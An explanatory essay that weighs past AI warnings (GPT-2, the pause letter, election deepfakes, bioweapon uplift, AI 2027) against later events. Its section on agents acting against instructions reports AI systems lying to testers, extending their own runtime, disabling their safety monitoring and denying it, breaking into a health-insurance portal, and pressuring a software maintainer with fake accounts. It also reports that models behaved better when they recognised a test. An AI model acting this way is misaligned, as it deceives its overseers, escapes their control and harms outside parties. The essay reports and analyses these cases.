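GPT-2 was a language model that could continue a piece of text coherently for a page or so. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) warned that people could use such systems to write misleading news, impersonate others and automate spam and abuse. OpenAI published only a small version, called this an experiment and said it wasn't sure the decision was right. It released larger versions in May and August. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) explains that the delays left time to study the risks between releases. In August OpenAI said it would publish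 the full model within months unless partners' findings or misuse of the previous version changed its mind, and it published the full model in November.

OpenAI's partners at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadism. In a study by its partners at Cornell, people gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, only slightly above the 6.72 they gave the next largest version. OpenAI had found discussion of using GPT-2 for spam but no strong evidence of misuse, though it acknowledged that it could not know about every threat.

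Some people acted less cautiously. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says that several researchers copied all or part of GPT-2, and that one, Connor Leahy, announced he would publish his copy in defiance of OpenAI. He later decided against it, but in August two graduate students published their own full-size copy. By November other organisations had released models larger than GPT-2.

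The best evidence on the GPT-2 warning is what happened after OpenAI stopped withholding the full model. Anyone has been able to download it since November 2019, and the predicted flood of fake text did not come from GPT-2. Few warnings get such a clear test, because people seldom remove a safeguard to see whether they needed it. The warning about GPT-2 was a false alarm, but the broader claim that language models would make deception easier has come true with later models. Since 2024, OpenAI has regularly reported shutting down accounts running scams and covert political campaigns.

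Critics objected to how OpenAI issued the warning as much as to its content. EFF, an American digital rights group, said the release strategy could have been much better and criticised OpenAI for hinting at dangers without backing them up. Oren Etzioni, who ran a research institute that also released a model in stages, praised the intent but questioned the fanfare. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told MIT Technology Review that people would need historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that OpenAI was creating one. His argument has some force as a case for practising for a danger, but it gives no reason to think GPT-2 was dangerous.

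### The pause letter and the extinction statement

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, published a letter calling on all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it. They presented most of the dangers as questions, such as whether we should let machines flood us with propaganda, automate all the jobs or replace us. These questions can't turn out to be false, and the signers gave no probability or date for the dangers.

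No company announced the pause the letter called for, so a pause can't explain why no catastrophe followed. If the signers had predicted that models slightly stronger than GPT-4 would cause a catastrophe, they would now be plainly wrong, because companies have released far stronger models. But many signers were worried about where the race was heading, and the past three years aren't enough to judge whether the letter was right about that.

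Two months later, Hinton, Altman, Amodei and hundreds of others signed a 22-word statement from the Center for AI Safety, saying reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. That November the British government held the first international summit on AI safety and founded an institute to test advanced models. President Biden ordered companies to share the results of safety tests, and President Trump cancelled the order in January 2025. The statement has no deadline either, but signers who put a figure on the risk usually meant the coming decades or this century, so it is too early to judge the warning. Nobody expected extinction by 2026, so the summit and the laws can't have been what prevented it.

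### Deepfakes in the 2024 elections

In January 2024 the World Economic Forum published a survey in which experts ranked misinformation, whether or not AI made it, as the most severe global risk of the next two years. Billions of people were about to vote, and many of the fears concerned *deepfakes*, which are realistic AI-made images, recordings or videos of real people. A few months earlier, a fake recording of a Slovak party leader discussing how to rig the election had spread two days before the vote, which his party lost.

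The warnings led to action. Twenty technology companies agreed in February 2024 to work against deceptive election content, and American regulators declared robocalls with AI-generated voices illegal without consent. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT had refused about 250,000 requests for pictures of the American candidates in the month before the November vote.

Some people did use AI to mislead voters. In January 2024 thousands of voters in New Hampshire got a call in which an AI copy of Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the primary. The political consultant who arranged it said he had wanted to alert the country to the danger of AI, so by his account the best-known American example was partly a warning. But Meta found that AI content made up less than 1 per cent of the misinformation its fact-checkers identified around that year's major elections. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer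 scientists at Princeton, examined 78 election deepfakes and found that half were not meant to deceive. They judged that people could have made the deceptive ones cheaply without AI.

The safeguards had a large gap. In August 2024 Musk's company X released an image generator that readily produced pictures of politicians, and people could already run other image models on their own computers with no restrictions. If the big companies' refusals had been preventing a disaster, we would expect these other tools to have caused one, and they didn't. That December, Romania's constitutional court annulled the first round of a presidential election over a suspected campaign to promote one candidate on TikTok, but deepfakes were not the main concern. Nobody can rule out that fakes changed a small number of votes somewhere, but at the scale people feared for 2024, the warning was mostly a false alarm.

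### Help with biological weapons

In July 2023, Amodei gave the US Senate a warning that was unusually easy to check. He said that unless developers added safeguards, there was a substantial risk that within two to three years AI would be able to supply the missing knowledge for large-scale biological attacks, allowing many more people to carry them out. The three years ended in July 2026.

Early tests of whether AI helps people make biological weapons were reassuring. In a RAND study from early 2024, teams that planned a biological attack with a language model did no better than teams with only the internet. But in Anthropic's 2025 tests of Claude Opus 4, plans by people using the model scored about two and a half times as high as plans by people without it. Anthropic couldn't rule out that the model would help a novice make a biological weapon, so in May 2025 it released the model with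 filters that block dangerous answers about biology. OpenAI took similar precautions with its ChatGPT agent in July. Making a virus still takes much more than a better plan. In a trial that summer by the research group Active Site, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks like those needed to make one. About 5 per cent of those with AI models completed the core tasks, against nearly 7 per cent of those with only the internet, a difference that chance could easily explain.

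No large attack using AI has come to light. Safeguards may have helped prevent one, but they cover only some models. Anyone can download an open-weight model, whose trained parameters are public, and retrain it until it no longer refuses harmful requests. These models are not far behind the leading closed models. According to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored higher on one general index in October than the OpenAI and Google models it was compared with. So models at least as capable as the first ones to get the safeguards have probably been available without them for some time.

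This weakens the claim that filters prevented an attack but doesn't refute it. Very few people want to kill thousands with a disease, so even if many more people became able to, there might be no attack within a year or two. The warning belongs under *possibly averted* because developers took the precaution Amodei asked for, but nobody has shown that it had an effect.

### *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells a detailed story in which AI takes over AI research during 2027, becomes far more intelligent than people and turns against its makers. In one ending, it has killed everyone by 2030. In the other, the leading company slows down and keeps control. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and his co-writers said their goal was "predictive accuracy" and that the story was not a recommendation. They also hoped to start a broad conversation about how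 to steer towards a good future, which would make their forecast wrong if it succeeded.

Their nonprofit, the AI Futures Project, has compared the story's predictions with events. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, estimated that measurable quantities had progressed at about 65 per cent of the story's pace, and later raised this to 75. The best score on a standard programming test in mid-2025 was 74.5 per cent, below the predicted 85, while OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. By August 2026 Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, estimated progress at 70 to 90 per cent of the story's pace.

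The forecasters graded their own predictions and had some choice over how to average the results. The revenue figures are easier for outsiders to check. Todd notes that the story predicted the largest AI company would have revenue of $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic's actual revenue was around $65 billion a year.

In November, METR, an independent organisation that tests AI, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because AI was helping with the research. METR would not have been surprised by any overall speed-up between 1.3 and 3 times. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that, on METR's estimate, the speed-up due to AI is five months ahead of the story. They now expect that in 2027 AI will probably be able to replace a company's entire human research staff, unless there is a substantial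 deliberate slowdown. Many readers found the story's forecast absurd in 2025, but events are close to its pace on most measures and ahead of it on one.

*AI 2027* does not forecast harm until 2027 at the earliest, and the response to it may have changed the outcome by then. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance read *AI 2027*, and that in July its writers and others proposed delaying superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, until 2040. Their plan would slow research, make companies disclose more, and spread power across more companies and countries. If governments adopted it and 2030 passed safely, that would not show that the story was wrong about the danger. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead say that their dates assume AI develops as fast as technically feasible, so a deliberate delay would not count against the dates either.

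### Agents that act against instructions

In 2008 the American computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that an AI pursuing almost any goal would have reasons to protect itself, gather resources and resist interference. Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky built on the argument, but none of the three said when the behaviour would appear.

AI misbehavior of this kind first appeared in tests. *The Lemoine Effect*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, lists cases in which OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude lied to the people testing them, and in which an automated scientist from Sakana AI tried to change its own code to give itself more time. The supplement concedes that nobody can tell whether these systems were scheming or playing the role of a rogue AI.

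In 2026 such behaviour reached systems outside the companies. By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that one agent broke into an Australian health-insurance data portal in June and that the government learned of it only in September. ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that two others treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and that one of them falsely denied it. The UK AI Security Institute, which grew out of the response to the 2023 warnings, tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 in July. Its *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that the model submitted malicious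 code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the person running it. The institute says no harm resulted.

The warning that capable agents would deceive people and get round controls has therefore come true on a small scale. The cause is less clear, since OpenAI says the two agents that weakened its monitoring may have been too persistent at their tasks. But disabling a monitor because it is in the way is close to what Omohundro described, even if the agent has no wish for power. The published cases also don't show how common the behaviour is, because companies choose which cases to disclose and outsiders don't know how many tasks the agents completed without trouble.

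In response, OpenAI announced in October that it had stopped training its most advanced models on the live internet, and AI Forecast Ledger quotes it as citing "significant risks". Anthropic suspended live internet access in its internal tests. If there are fewer incidents in 2027, some people will probably say the alarm of 2026 was exaggerated. Researchers could check that claim, because the incidents and the precautions have dates and they can run the same model with and without a precaution, which nobody can do with a war. A company that claimed to have prevented incidents could then show what it did and how much difference it made.

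### What the critics get right

In *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, James Lewis of the Washington think tank CSIS calls fear of AI the latest in a series of panics that all proved wrong. His examples include a magazine's 1964 announcement that the world had entered an age of famine and a pundit's 2019 prediction that the next pandemic would kill tens of millions.

The pandemic is a poor example. Lewis compares the prediction with the 7 million deaths attributed to Covid-19, but that figure includes only confirmed deaths. The World Health Organization estimated almost 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021 alone, and some estimates for the whole pandemic are well above 20 million. The famine may have been partly averted, because new varieties raised India's wheat harvest from about 12 million tonnes in 1965 to 20 million in 1970. But Norman Borlaug had been breeding these varieties in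 Mexico since the 1940s, so the famous warnings can't fully explain the larger harvest. Lewis accepts that nuclear war was a real threat to humanity, and that dismantling weapons reduced it. A list of panics chosen because nothing happened can't show how often warnings are wrong, just as Schubert's list of successful responses can't show how often people respond.

Lewis has a stronger point when he complains that a frightening story draws a larger audience. The pause letter and the extinction statement are impossible to refute as written, because after every safe year their defenders can say that the danger is still to come or that the warning helped avert it.

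The blogger Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, defends the first answer in Astral Codex Ten's *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*. In his example, a doctor warns a patient that 100 milligrams of an untested drug may not be safe. The patient takes it anyway and is fine. The same thing happens at 250 milligrams and again at 500, so the patient stops listening, takes 1,000 and dies. Each safe dose showed only that the drug was safe at that dose. Alexander contrasts this with a woman who announces before every election that the Republicans will abolish democracy if they win. That danger doesn't have to grow with each election, so she should lose credibility each time they win and democracy survives, quickly if she said its end was almost certain and slowly if she gave it a small chance.

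The same arithmetic applies to AI. Suppose one forecaster gives each new generation of models a 20 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, another gives it 1 per cent, and we begin by trusting them equally. After five safe generations, the probability that the first is right has fallen from 50 to 26 per cent. If the first forecaster had instead put the risk at zero for the first two generations, and at 0.5, 1 and 2 per cent for the next three, that probability would still be about 50 per cent. Safe early generations therefore don't refute a warning about a danger that grows with capability, provided the forecaster said beforehand how it would grow. Hardly any of the famous warnings did this, and without such a commitment a forecaster can revise the expected growth after every safe year.

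The drug comparison is also imperfect because the manufacturer isn't making the drug safer between doses, while AI developers are at least trying to make their models safer. Newer Claude models attacked less often when the UK institute repeated its July test. Their outputs also stated more often that they were being tested, so they may have attacked less partly because they recognized the test.

Critics also say the dates keep moving. In January 2026 the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that Kokotajlo and his colleagues now expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s rather than in 2027, and had put superintelligence at 2034. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* replies that such reports compared the most likely year in the old forecast with the median in the new one.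 The two can be years apart. If someone gives AI a 20 per cent chance of matching top experts in 2027, 15 per cent in each of the next two years, and spreads the other half over later decades, the most likely year is 2027, but the chance doesn't reach one half until the end of 2029. Kokotajlo's median was already 2028 when *AI 2027* came out.

The project has published the dates by which Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland thought AI had a 50% chance of matching top human experts at virtually all mental tasks.

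| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025, when *AI 2027* came out | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) attribute the shift of about a year and a half reflected in the last row mainly to unexpectedly fast progress in coding. In November, they and their colleagues gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance of reaching the milestone before 2028.

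These forecasters have moved their dates both earlier and later and given reasons, whereas people who only wanted to keep a failed prophecy alive would move the date later every time. Their dates have been better than most, but their models have been overconfident. Kokotajlo's median moved about two and a half years later in nine months, and then about a year and a half earlier within the next three. In August, even the most aggressive of their models assigned less than a 4 per cent chance to the speed-up that METR's report implied three months later.

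The charge of commercial motive is stronger when a company is the only source of evidence, as OpenAI was when it announced GPT-2. It is weaker when outsiders do the testing, or when the evidence is bad publicity, such as a break-in at a health-insurance portal. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays an Axios report of November 2026, based on more than two dozen sources, that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer think their most capable internal models can be safely released. Outsiders can't check this because they can't test the models.

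In *The Lemoine Effect*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the most easily alarmed person always speaks first, that people rightly dismiss the alarm, and that society then ignores the issue even when the technology has caught up. The effect is named after Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who was ridiculed in 2022 for saying that the company's chatbot was sentient. GPT-2 should be a good example, because sceptics have cited it against later warnings for years. But the effect can't be as strong as Yudkowsky and Soares say, because seven years after GPT-2, OpenAI staff were again asking whether their best model was safe to release.
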